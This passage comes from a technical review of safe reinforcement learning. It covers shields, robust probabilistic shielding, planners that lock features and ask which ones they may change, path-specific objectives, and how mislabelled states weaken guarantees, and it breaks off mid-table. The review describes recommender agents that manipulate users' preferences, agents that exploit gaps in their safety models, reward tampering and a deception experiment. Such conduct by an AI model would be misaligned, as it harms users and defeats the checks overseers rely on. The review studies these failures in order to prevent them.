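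The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to find it by working backwards. The computer starts with a list of the unsafe states. It adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a move that leads to a state on the list. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The states not on the list form the winning region.

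The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the game in the winning region. It can therefore block an action long before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake well before the edge.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both give the same guarantee. A post-posed shield has to stay on after training, because the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions that the shield replaced during training.

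### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The modeller knows these limits:

- With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. With it closed, nothing flows in.
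- Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes the same tank with one state for each whole litre, so the shield's limits are easy to check by hand.

If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres, the tank could run dry, because the valve has to stay closed for three seconds and up to 1 litre can flow out each second. The shield therefore has to block this action. If the agent closes the valve at 4 litres, at least 1 litre is left after three seconds. The valve can then open again, and from then on at least as much water flows in as out. So 4 litres is the lowest level at which closing the valve is safe.

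The upper limit works the same way. If the agent opens the valve, up to 6 litres may flow in over three seconds while nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, and from 94 it can reach 100, which counts as overflowing. The published shield has the same limits. It keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres and doesn't let the agent open the valve above 93. The game used to build the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

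### When the real outflow is higher

Suppose someone connects a second tap, so up to 2 litres can flow out each second. Nobody updates the abstraction, so the shield still lets the agent close the valve at 4 litres or more. The table shows the worst case, in litres.

| Level when the valve closes | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | dry | dry |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | dry |
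| 6 | 4 | 2 | dry |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Closing the valve at 4, 5 or 6 litres is no longer safe, but the shield permits it. If up to m litres can flow out each second, the lowest whole-litre level that stays safe for three seconds is 3m + 1. With an outflow of up to 3 litres a second, the shield therefore permits closing the valve at unsafe levels from 4 to 9 litres. The upper limit of 93 is still safe because extra outflow only lowers the level.

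Even 7 litres is enough only if the high outflow soon stops or the inflow rises to match it. In the model, the inflow can be as low as 1 litre per second with the valve open. If the outflow stays at 2 litres per second, the tank can therefore lose 1 litre per second, and a tank holding 99 litres would be dry after 99 seconds. No level is safe under these conditions, so the true winning region is empty.

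If a cautious modeller had allowed for an outflow of 2 litres from the start, the environment player could have emptied the tank from any level, so there would have been no winning strategy and no shield. Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirements, if possible. The modeller could also look for a justified limit on how long the high outflow lasts, or fit a larger inlet pipe. An abstraction therefore has to include the real tank's behaviour while still leaving the agent a safe strategy.

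In the published construction, the shield also stops restricting the agent once it observes something that the abstraction rules out, unless an engineer adds an alarm or a fallback. An observation that proves the abstraction wrong, such as the level falling by 2 litres in a second, moves the game to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a *paradise state*, which counts as a permanent win for the system. This is reasonable, because the system only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. But every action from a paradise state leads back to a winning state, so the shield's rule permits every action from then on.

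### The theorem and its conditions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove their result in the running text and don't collect the conditions in a numbered theorem. Some appear as explicit assumptions, while others are part of the definitions or the proof. Put together, the conditions are:

1. The environment is an MDP, and the observer function gives the shield the correct observation of each state.
2. The specification is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.
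3. The abstraction allows every sequence of observations and actions that the real MDP can produce.
4. The game starts in the winning region.
5. Every action passes through the shield, both during training and afterwards.

If all of these hold, the environment, the agent and the shield can together produce only sequences of states and actions that satisfy the specification. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one action. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the learner receives the shield's current state as an input. They need this to show that learning still converges, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

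The shield is also provably no stricter than the abstraction requires, a property called *minimal interference*. If the shield blocks an action, then in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did later.

The safety proof is by induction. The game starts in the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that keep it there, whatever the next observation is, so the game is in the winning region at every step. No unsafe state is in the winning region, so the agent never reaches one.

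This argument holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions. It may choose at random, follow a badly trained network, or search every permitted plan for the highest reward. An agent that optimises better still can't find a permitted route to an unsafe state, because the model contains none. This is an advantage over Constrained Policy Optimization, whose bound depends on how the policy changes at each update.

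But the proof covers only the actions and dynamics in the model, so it does not cover an omitted action such as opening a drain. If the model is wrong, optimisation can make the agent less safe. In the tank experiment, energy use depends on the water level and has several local minima. If one of these were at 5 litres, an agent that had learned to save energy would keep returning to a level that the new tap had made unsafe, while an agent that acted at random might rarely be there. The trained agent would then run the tank dry more often, even though the theorem would be equally valid for both.

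Könighofer and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, acknowledge the limitation that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". The 2017 experiments don't test what happens when that model is wrong. The shielded agents never broke the rules in the grid worlds, the driving task or a submarine video game, but the grid-world shields, for example, used an exact model of the environment.

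### Shields that limit risk

An absolute guarantee is often impossible. A delivery drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft fly unpredictably, and a shield that allowed for every manoeuvre they could make might have to keep the drone on the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a probabilistic model and blocks only actions that are too risky.

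For each action a, their program calculates v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If the lowest value among the available actions is v*, the shield permits a when

δ · v(a) ≤ v*

With δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. The limit is relative to the safest action, so it doesn't cap the absolute risk. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a 1% risk, the shield permits actions with up to a 2% risk, but if the safest has a 40% risk, it permits up to 80%. If a risk-free action exists, the shield permits only risk-free actions for any δ above 0.

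The value v(a) also assumes that the agent will make the safest choices from then on, which the shield doesn't require. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. A shield with a fixed limit can have the same problem, as an example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. An agent takes four steps. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of ending in a bad state. The total risk must not exceed 10%. A shield that checks each step separately can permit B every time, because the agent could always choose A afterwards. An agent that takes B at all four steps has a risk of

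1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

which is more than three times the limit.

The guarantee also depends on the length of time it covers. Over an unlimited time, even a very unlikely violation usually becomes almost certain, and errors in the model add up. Jansen and colleagues therefore looked only ten steps ahead in their experiments. Like the safe-return guarantee for the Mars rover, their limit covers only a short period and does not limit the total risk.

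They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. They estimated the probabilities of the ghosts' moves by counting moves in small practice mazes. Each episode ends when the player collects every dot or a ghost catches it. The table gives the share of 300 training episodes that the player won.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
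|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in all four mazes and helped a lot in the small ones. But the ghosts still caught the shielded player in 16% of episodes in the easiest maze and in practically all of them in the hardest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield also relaxed its limit whenever the player stopped making progress. It reduced the risk over the next few steps but did not ensure the player's safety for a whole game.

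### Learning the probabilities from data

Probabilities estimated by counting moves may be wrong. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a stronger guarantee for a shield with exact probabilities, but calls knowing the safety-relevant dynamics a strong assumption, which most shielding methods make. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with ranges learned from data.

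Their program tries every action in every state many times in a simulator and counts how often each next state follows. It uses the counts to calculate a *confidence interval* for each transition, a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. These intervals define a *robust MDP*, in which each action has a set of possible transition probabilities. The shield is based on the worst probabilities in the set.

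Suppose a model has 10,000 possible transitions, and all the intervals must be right at once with 95% confidence. If an action has never led to a bad state in 100 tries, the interval for that transition still goes up to about 12%. The upper limit falls to 1.3% after 1,000 tries without a bad state, and to 0.06% after 20,000. With little data, the shield has to treat an action as risky even if nothing has ever gone wrong.

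The shield also avoids the problem of repeated risks by giving the agent a *violation budget*. The budget starts at p, the highest permitted probability of breaking the specification over the whole run. At each step, the worst-case expected budget for the next step must not exceed the current budget. In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 10%. Taking B once uses all of it, so only A is permitted afterwards. If the data show only that the risk of B is between 5% and 15%, the shield must use the 15% figure, so it doesn't let the agent choose B with certainty. It permits a random choice that takes B with probability two thirds, since two thirds of 15% is 10%.

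Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals, every policy that the shield permits satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − p. This holds in the real MDP as well as the learned one and, as in the absolute theorem, however well the policy is optimised. The guarantee involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The confidence level is the chance that the learned intervals are correct, and 1 − p is the minimum chance that a run is safe if they are. If both are 95%, the theorem guarantees only about a 90% chance overall that a run is safe. If the intervals are wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing for any run, because every run uses the same intervals.

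They tested the shield in six simulated environments: two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid with bombs, and a media-streaming task. They used a confidence level of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The required probability of safety was 99% in one version of the grid and 95% in ordinary Pac-Man, but only 50% in the other four environments. A shield can meet a 50% requirement even if the agent hits a bomb in nearly half of its runs.

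The robust shields met the required level in these tests wherever the program could build them. A comparison shield, built as if the estimates were exact, often fell short with small and medium samples, although its agents often earned high rewards. Because the robust method is cautious, its agents earned less when there were few samples, and in a version of Pac-Man with slippery moves the sets were then so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the samples increased, rewards came close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

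These results support the theorem, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to check a high requirement. A policy that broke the specification in one episode in twenty would complete 15 episodes without a violation about 46% of the time.

The method also needs a lot of data. The Pac-Man model has 4,624 states even without the coins that the player collects. Sampling just one action 20,000 times in each state would take over 92 million simulated moves. Some of these moves lead straight into a ghost, because the program has to sample dangerous actions too. That does no harm in a simulator, but the resulting intervals describe the simulator. If the simulated ghosts are slower than the real ones, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

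In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probabilities while the agent explores, and recalculate the shield as the data come in. An action's estimated risk is an interval, which may include the limit. If the limit is 20% and the interval is 10% to 30%, a *robust* shield blocks the action and an *optimistic* one permits it. A robust shield may block so much that the agent can't collect the data that would narrow the interval, while an optimistic one may permit an action whose risk exceeds the limit. These shields look a fixed number of steps ahead and don't keep track of risks already taken, so the agent can reach a state in which no action meets the limit. The shield then permits the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe, which means the risk can be above the limit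 even when the shield is working.

Waga and colleagues start without any model. Their shield learns from the agent's experience and permits actions the agent has never tried, because blocking them would stop the agent from exploring. The shield significantly reduced violations during training, but the agent has to make some mistakes before the shield can learn to prevent them.

### What the modeller must still know

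Robust shielding removes the need to know the exact probabilities. The modeller must still provide the following:

- **The states and actions.** If there are too many states, the modeller needs a finite abstraction that groups them. States in the same group must have the same safety labels, the same available actions and the same possible transition probabilities between groups.
- **The specification and its labels.** Someone has to say which states contain a bomb or a ghost, which sequences of events break the rules, and how high a probability of violation is acceptable.
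- **The possible transitions, or a minimum probability for them.** No number of samples can prove that something never happens. The modeller therefore has to list the possible transitions or assume that each has at least a certain probability.
- **A source of samples.** The program needs data on every action in every state, from a process with the same probabilities as the real environment.

The minimum probability is easy to get wrong for rare accidents. Suppose a robot's push breaks a vase once in 100,000 times. There is an 82% chance that 20,000 samples contain no broken vase. If the modeller assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1%, and the model has the same 10,000 transitions as before, 20,000 samples without a breakage are enough for the program to treat breakage as impossible. If the modeller had listed breakage as possible, the program would have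 kept a small risk of it in the model.

More data can correct a poor probability estimate but not a wrong safety label. If the modeller's map marks a square with a bomb as safe, that square is a missed state. More sampling will give a more precise estimate of how often each move leads there, but the shield still won't limit how often the agent goes there.

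## Reading guarantees about features an agent must not change or use

Sampling can't correct a wrong label, but an agent can ask a person, who may know the right one. Zhang and colleagues, whose robot has to cross a room to reach a switch, let the robot ask which things it may change and guarantee that it will change nothing else. Farquhar and colleagues deal with parts of the world, such as a person's tastes, for which a yes or no answer about whether the agent may change them is not enough. They give a weaker guarantee that the agent has no incentive to control those parts, though it may still affect them.

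### Forbidding a change with a linear program

At the start, the robot in the room is allowed to change two features, its own location and the switch. The three doors, the three boxes and the carpet are unknown, so for now it must leave all seven alone.

The planner finds the best permitted policy by solving a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its variables are the occupancies x(s, a), where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The planner maximises

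Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to two constraints:

- For every state s′, Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a), plus 1 if s′ is the starting state.
- x(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

The sum is the expected total reward. The first constraint keeps the occupancies consistent with the dynamics, since the robot can be in a state only as often as it starts there or moves there. The second forbids the changes. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides each x(s, a) by the total occupancy of s, which gives the probability of taking a in s.

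Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy dirties the carpet on its third move half the time. The dirty-carpet states have an occupancy of at least 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36. The constraint requires 0, so the planner rejects the policy. It would also reject a policy that dirtied the carpet once in a million runs. The program is a constrained MDP with a cost limit of zero, so its guarantee covers every run in the model, not just the average.

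This strictness is awkward when actions have uncertain results. If walking past a box has any chance of nudging it, the robot can't walk past. Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggest that the modeller could cap the occupancy of unsafe states instead, but then the guarantee is again about an average. For large problems, the linear program also becomes too big to solve. Approximate methods can handle these problems but may not guarantee safety.

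### Which questions are worth asking

The robot could ask about all seven unknown features, but Zhang and colleagues consider this unbearably tedious for the person. They want the robot to ask only about features that could affect its plan.

A feature is *relevant* if, for some combination of answers, the robot's best permitted policy would change it. The best policy for a given combination is a *dominating policy*. With seven unknown features there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but the planner can find all the dominating policies in the room by solving five linear programs:

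1. With nothing locked, the best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best route moves the first box and opens the second door, so both of those are relevant.
3. With the carpet and the first box locked, the robot moves the second box instead and opens the same door.
4. With the carpet and the second door locked, there is no route to the switch. Locking anything else as well can't help, so the planner skips every larger combination that includes these two.
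5. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the robot walks round the boxes and only opens the door.

Four features are relevant, which gives 16 combinations. The planner skips 11 of the 16 because it can already determine their results. For example, the carpet route is the best policy for any combination that leaves the carpet free. Nobody has to answer a question about the third box or the outer door, because no best route changes them.

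The robot may still have too many questions to ask. The 2018 paper is mostly about a robot that already has a safe policy and may ask the person only once, about at most k features. The robot chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most reward it could lose by asking that question instead of a better one.

Suppose the robot knows that it may open the second door but must not dirty the carpet. It can walk round the boxes in 14 steps. Moving the first box would shorten the route to 9 steps, and moving the second to 10. The robot may ask about only one box. If it asks about the first, the worst case is that the first is locked and the second is free. The robot then takes 14 steps, whereas asking about the second would have led to a 10-step route, so the maximum regret is 4 steps. If it asks about the second, the worst case is that the second is locked and the first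 is free, and the maximum regret is 14 − 9 = 5 steps. It should therefore ask about the first box, which has the smaller maximum regret. This *minimax-regret* rule doesn't require estimating how likely each answer is.

A badly chosen question can't make the robot less safe. The zero constraints still cover every feature that nobody has declared free, so the robot only takes a longer route than necessary. A modeller can therefore use a rough method to choose questions without weakening the guarantee, as long as the robot still calculates its final policy with the exact constraints.

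Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in 1,500 random rooms of 6 by 6 squares. Each room had ten carpets, which the robot generally preferred to walk on, and a carpet-free path along two walls. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and it scaled better as the number of features in the question grew. A greedy heuristic did nearly as well with small questions, but fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

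### When the robot has no safe policy yet

A robot that stands still changes nothing, so it satisfies every constraint on locked features. The 2020 paper also requires the robot to reach the goal, and considers a robot that doesn't yet know any permitted way to do so. This robot asks one question at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It succeeds when some dominating policy changes only free features, and it can stop and report failure when every dominating policy would change at least one locked feature.

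The robot now also needs a probability that each unknown feature is free. In an example with the same structure as the room, the carpet is locked, so the robot needs the second door and one of two boxes. The door is free with probability 50% and each box with probability 60%. If the robot asks about the door first, a "no" settles the matter at once. If the answer is "yes", it asks about one box, and it needs to ask about the other only if the first is locked. The expected number of questions is

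1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

A simpler rule is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about its most promising feature. An agent following this rule asks about a box first and needs 2.24 questions on average, because the answer about the box is useless if the door turns out to be locked.

Finding the best sequence of questions is slow: it took about 41 seconds of computation per question with 14 carpets in a 6 by 6 room. Across 200 random rooms for each setting, two heuristics came close to the best sequence in a small fraction of that time. The slightly slower of the two also did best in 10 by 10 rooms with 40 carpets.

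Both sets of experiments measure the quality of the questions and the computing time. They can't test the safety guarantee, because the simulated person always answers correctly and the simulated room matches the planner's model exactly.

### What the robot must already know

The transition function T appears in the first constraint of the linear program, so the zeros in the second constraint are meaningful only if T is correct. Zhang and colleagues give the robot T in advance and let it ask only about permissions. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) supports this division on the grounds that dynamics are often fairly stable within a domain, while preferences vary between users and normally can't be observed directly as transitions can. That is reasonable for a machine that works in the same factory for years. But Zhang and colleagues'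 2020 paper explains the robot's uncertainty about preferences by saying that it may be new to the building, in which case it might not know which boxes topple either.

The labels must also match the person's own labels, and asking the person doesn't ensure that. The planner treats each answer as true and final, so if the person forgets that a box contains glassware and says "yes", the guarantee covers a policy that breaks the glassware.

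Both papers assume that the labels are independent. If they are not, even true answers can mislead. Zhang and colleagues mention a household in which interior doors may stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed, and they point out that an open door can let a cat escape. A person thinking about one door at a time might say "yes" to each, and the planner would then consider it safe to open both. The modeller can fix this case by adding finer labels, such as "revertible" for a door that the robot may open but must close by the end, but each added label gives the planner more combinations to examine.

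Comparing features with their starting values also works only if only the robot changes them, which the 2020 paper assumes. If the cat's location were a locked feature, the linear program would have no solution unless the robot could keep the cat still.

People can also supply information about side effects without answering yes-or-no questions. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lists demonstrations, corrections, critiques, rankings of whole courses of action, and facial expressions. It uses feedback to learn a penalty for side effects. This requires less foresight from the person, but a penalty discourages harmful changes without forbidding them, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty.

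### Delicate state and the incentive to control it

Some features are impossible to lock. A system that recommends articles will influence its users' interests whatever it shows them, and it is hard to say which influence would be good. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why part of the state might be unsuitable to reward directly. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with people's political views. The law may forbid deliberately influencing it, as with the market price of an asset. Or it may be the machinery that calculates the reward, in which case an agent that altered it might also remove the penalty for doing so.

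For such delicate states they try to remove the agent's *instrumental control incentive*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows show what affects what. The nodes are the agent's decisions, its rewards (or "utilities"), and other variables. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if its best policies would earn a different expected reward when X is given the value it would have had under some other action.

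In the ice-cream example, an agent pushes a person off the short path. If we keep the agent's actions but put the person back where they would have stood without the push, those actions earn no reward. The agent was therefore using the person's position as a means to the reward.

Another test uses only the graph. Such an incentive over X is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that this test can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists or how strong it is.

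The definition concerns optimal policies, so it describes what the training objective favours. A partly trained network may behave differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) also distinguishes the definition from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

### Scoring an action as if the delicate state had taken its natural course

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by changing how training scores an action. They call the new score a *path-specific objective*. The designer's program calculates it in four steps:

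1. Choose a default course of action that the designer trusts.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would develop under that default.
3. Simulate the action that the agent is considering. The robust state responds to this action, but the delicate state takes the values from step 2.
4. Give the agent the reward from this partly imaginary simulation.

The action can't raise its score by changing the delicate state, because the simulation ignores that change. In the diagram, this removes every arrow that leads from the agent's action, directly or through the robust state, into the delicate state. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still takes the delicate state into account.

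The delicate values in step 2 must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under consideration, or the incentive returns. If a whole default policy can't be simulated, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops or hold the state at its current value. Either choice removes the incentive, but a poor estimate of the state's natural course makes the score less accurate.

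This method also relies on a model. The score combines the consequences of one action with the delicate state that would have followed from another, so no real-world experiment can determine it without further assumptions, except for effects over a single time step. A simulator can calculate both, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulated environment unless the simulator is accurate.

### The barging example

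Farquhar and colleagues use these rewards for the ice-cream example, with the person's position as the delicate state:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1; the episode ends | Reward 1; the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; the episode ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0; the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

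An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person stays at their current position. While the person is on the path, the short way is worth 0 even if the agent pushes them, and the long way is worth 1, so the agent takes the long way. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the objective fixes their position at "river", and the short way is worth 10.

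The last case matters when the agent acts at random 10% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues report an expected reward of 1.43, which is what we get if the random choice falls only on actions that do something. The agent then pushes the person by accident in 5% of runs. From there it takes the short way 95% of the time and the long way 5% of the time, which is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55. The total is

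0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9.55 ≈ 1.43

(If the random choice were spread evenly over all three actions, the total would be about 1.30.)

They also calculate a score based on what people actually want, with a penalty of 11 for pushing the person. The ordinary agent scores 10 − 11 = −1 and the path-specific agent about 0.9. By the same arithmetic, an agent that refused the short way even after an accident would score about 0.45. They consider it an advantage that the path-specific agent adapts to a change it did not seek.

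The guarantee in this example covers only the agent's incentives, so it holds even though the person ends up in the river in one run in twenty. If the agent acted at random 20% of the time, its expected reward would rise to about 1.8, so a designer who chose between finished agents by reward would pick the more random one. The game has no action for pulling the person out, but even if it did, the agent would have no reason to use it, because its training objective would not count any benefit from moving the person.

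### The recommender experiment

A recommender system has many chances to influence its users. A commenter on the post *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), describes a system that suggests five posts in turn to a user who leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a panda post, but after one click on a panda post they like pandas so much that they click on all the rest. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2. A system that maximises clicks will therefore show panda posts and change the user's tastes. If the score leaves out the effect of that change, the panda posts count for only about 0.66 clicks and the system shows cats.

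Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation picks some users, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. A user's preferences set the probability of a click. Users who click become more loyal and appear more often. All users become a little more interested in the types of article they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated the preferences as delicate and the loyalty as robust, because they think it is fine to win loyalty by giving good service.

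In the ordinary version, the networks gradually favour predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. For the path-specific version, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which networks to copy. They tried three estimates of the natural course of preferences. One held preferences at their starting values, another assumed that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at each step, and the third simulated random recommendations.

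Over 100 random seeds and 2,000 training steps, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and simulating random recommendations did marginally best. Accuracy stayed about the same, and so did the change in loyalty, which none of the three was meant to prevent. An older remedy, which moves the networks to a different group of users at every step, reduced the drift at first but increased it later.

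But preferences still drifted under all three versions. They drifted even when the system made recommendations at random, with no learning and therefore no incentive. The cause is the rule that users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often than a random one, so it moves their preferences faster even if its objective doesn't reward this.

### Why removing the incentive isn't enough

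A single dirty carpet in the model would refute the claim that the robot never changes a locked feature, but even a large change in users' tastes is compatible with the claim that a recommender has no incentive to control them. Carey therefore recommends different tools for different worries. A path-specific objective is suitable if the worry is deliberate manipulation, and it leaves users free to discover new interests. If political content creators are drawing users towards extremism, the designer may want the system to resist the drift. A penalty for departing from a baseline is then more appropriate, though it gives the agent an incentive to control users' views to keep them where they were.

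Removing the incentive can also remove useful influence. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained an agent to send signals to another agent in two simple games. In one game, a weak player could pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. When trained with a path-specific objective, which ignored the signal's effect on the attacker, the player learned to signal honestly. In the other game, the signaller knew a number that its partner had to guess, and it could earn a reward only by influencing the guess, so the path-specific agent learned nothing. With a shield that rejected only deceptive policies, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games, but the shield had to check every possible situation and needed a safe policy to start from.

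A path-specific objective makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable. Farquhar and colleagues compare the difference between stable and manipulable states to the difference between safety and security in software. If a program makes users type "Delete my repo" before it deletes their files, accidents are unlikely, but an attacker can still type the words. Their method suits a state that is similarly protected against accidents but not against deliberate attempts to change it.

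A single case like the random recommender disproves stability. Proving it requires showing that no ordinary behaviour is likely to cause harm, and it is not clear what counts as ordinary. A delicate state is manipulable by definition, so some sequence of actions harms it, and an agent with a different goal might happen to take those actions. Stability is therefore an empirical question. A modeller can test many behaviours and find no harm, but the result applies only to behaviours like those tested, and a more capable agent may behave differently.

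They think stability is plausible for a part of the system that engineers can isolate, such as the code that calculates the reward. They also think it is plausible for political preferences, because people already face influences from many directions, but they give a counterexample. If the content that interests a user most also radicalises them, a recommender designed only to interest the user will radicalise them anyway.

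Armstrong and Gorman describe how a learning system could reproduce the manipulation that the objective was meant to remove. In their example, a game company's program chooses opponents for new players. Players who lose to someone with an expensive mace overrate the mace and buy it, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The designer treats the players' opinion of the weapons as delicate and tells the program to predict purchases as if that opinion had not changed. But players who face the mace also learn to use it. In the data, the changed opinion and the new skill always occur together, so the program could attribute the purchases to either. If it attributes them to the skill, which the designer did not mark as delicate, it will keep matching new players against the mace. In the comments on the post, the researchers who had proposed the incentive test agreed that a variable without a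 control incentive is not safe from the agent's influence. Armstrong replied that the problem is worse, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Whether an incentive exists can also depend on how the modeller describes the agent. In Carey's example, a program learns to predict the reward of each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the modeller regards the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, it may have an incentive to control the next state of its environment. If the modeller regards only the part that picks the highest prediction as the agent, its effect on the next state is a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the program is the same and would do the same harm.

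Several earlier proposals are special cases of the path-specific objective. One learns a model of a user's preferences and freezes it, so the system gains nothing by changing the user's actual preferences. Others prevent an agent from benefiting from tampering with its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these methods also need the protected state to be stable, which they say earlier work had not acknowledged.

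## Calculating what a wrong label or a wrong model costs

Only testing can show whether a delicate state is stable. For a cost limit, a locked feature or a shield, a reader can calculate how much an error in the labels or the dynamics adds to the risk. The probability calculation is simple, but it's hard to find reliable estimates to put into it.

### Missed states and the chance of harm

Suppose the model's dynamics are right but some of its labels may be wrong. Let U be the truly unsafe states and L the states that the modeller labelled unsafe. The missed states, M, are those in U but not in L. Every truly unsafe state is in L or M, so a run that reaches U must reach at least one of them:

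P(reach U) ≤ P(reach L) + P(reach M)

A shield or a locked feature makes P(reach L) zero. The true risk then equals P(reach M), because every missed state is unsafe. The proof does not limit P(reach M), so the true risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100% while the guarantee still holds.

Labeling a safe state as unsafe makes the bound looser but never invalid. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) therefore allows this error in its approximate labels but requires them to mark every unsafe state as unsafe.

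### Occupancy times label error

For expected cost, the effect of wrong labels has an exact formula. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes a policy's expected return as its occupancy of each state and action multiplied by the reward there, then summed. The same holds for costs. If x(s) is the policy's occupancy of state s, c(s) the true cost and ĉ(s) the cost in the model, then

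true expected cost = Σ x(s) · ĉ(s) + Σ x(s) · [c(s) − ĉ(s)]

The first sum is the modelled cost, and the second is occupancy times label error. If costs are either 0 or 1, each unsafe state labelled safe adds its occupancy to the modelled cost, and each safe state labelled unsafe subtracts its occupancy.

In an invented example, a robot has a modelled cost of 10 per episode, without discounting, and a limit of 25. It also spends an average of 20 steps per episode on an unsafe square that the model labels safe, so its true cost is 30 and it breaks the limit. If 5 of the 10 modelled unsafe steps were on a square that is really harmless, the true cost would be 25, which meets the limit. The two errors would partly offset each other in the average, but the robot would still spend 20 steps per episode on the missed square.

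A label can also correctly mark a state as unsafe but misstate how unsafe it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) studies costs learned from people's comparisons of trajectories. A common way of learning these costs can underestimate the expected cost when the true costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few accidents are far worse than the rest.

### Fifty routes and one missed square

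The share of states that a partition mislabels is a poor measure of risk. In an invented example, a robot can reach its goal by 50 routes that have no squares in common. The shortest crosses 10 squares and the other 49 cross 20 each, which makes 990 squares. The modeller has labelled 989 of them correctly, but has labelled one unsafe square on the shortest route "safe". If the robot takes the shortest route, it will cross that unsafe square, even though only one label in 990 is wrong.

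The share of missed states is about 0.1%. The table shows what happens as the robot gets better at finding short routes. In the two middle rows, the robot chooses each route with probability proportional to e^(−k × length), so a larger k means a stronger preference for short routes.

| How the robot chooses | Episodes that cross the missed square | Average route length | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|
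| At random | 2% | 19.8 | 0 |
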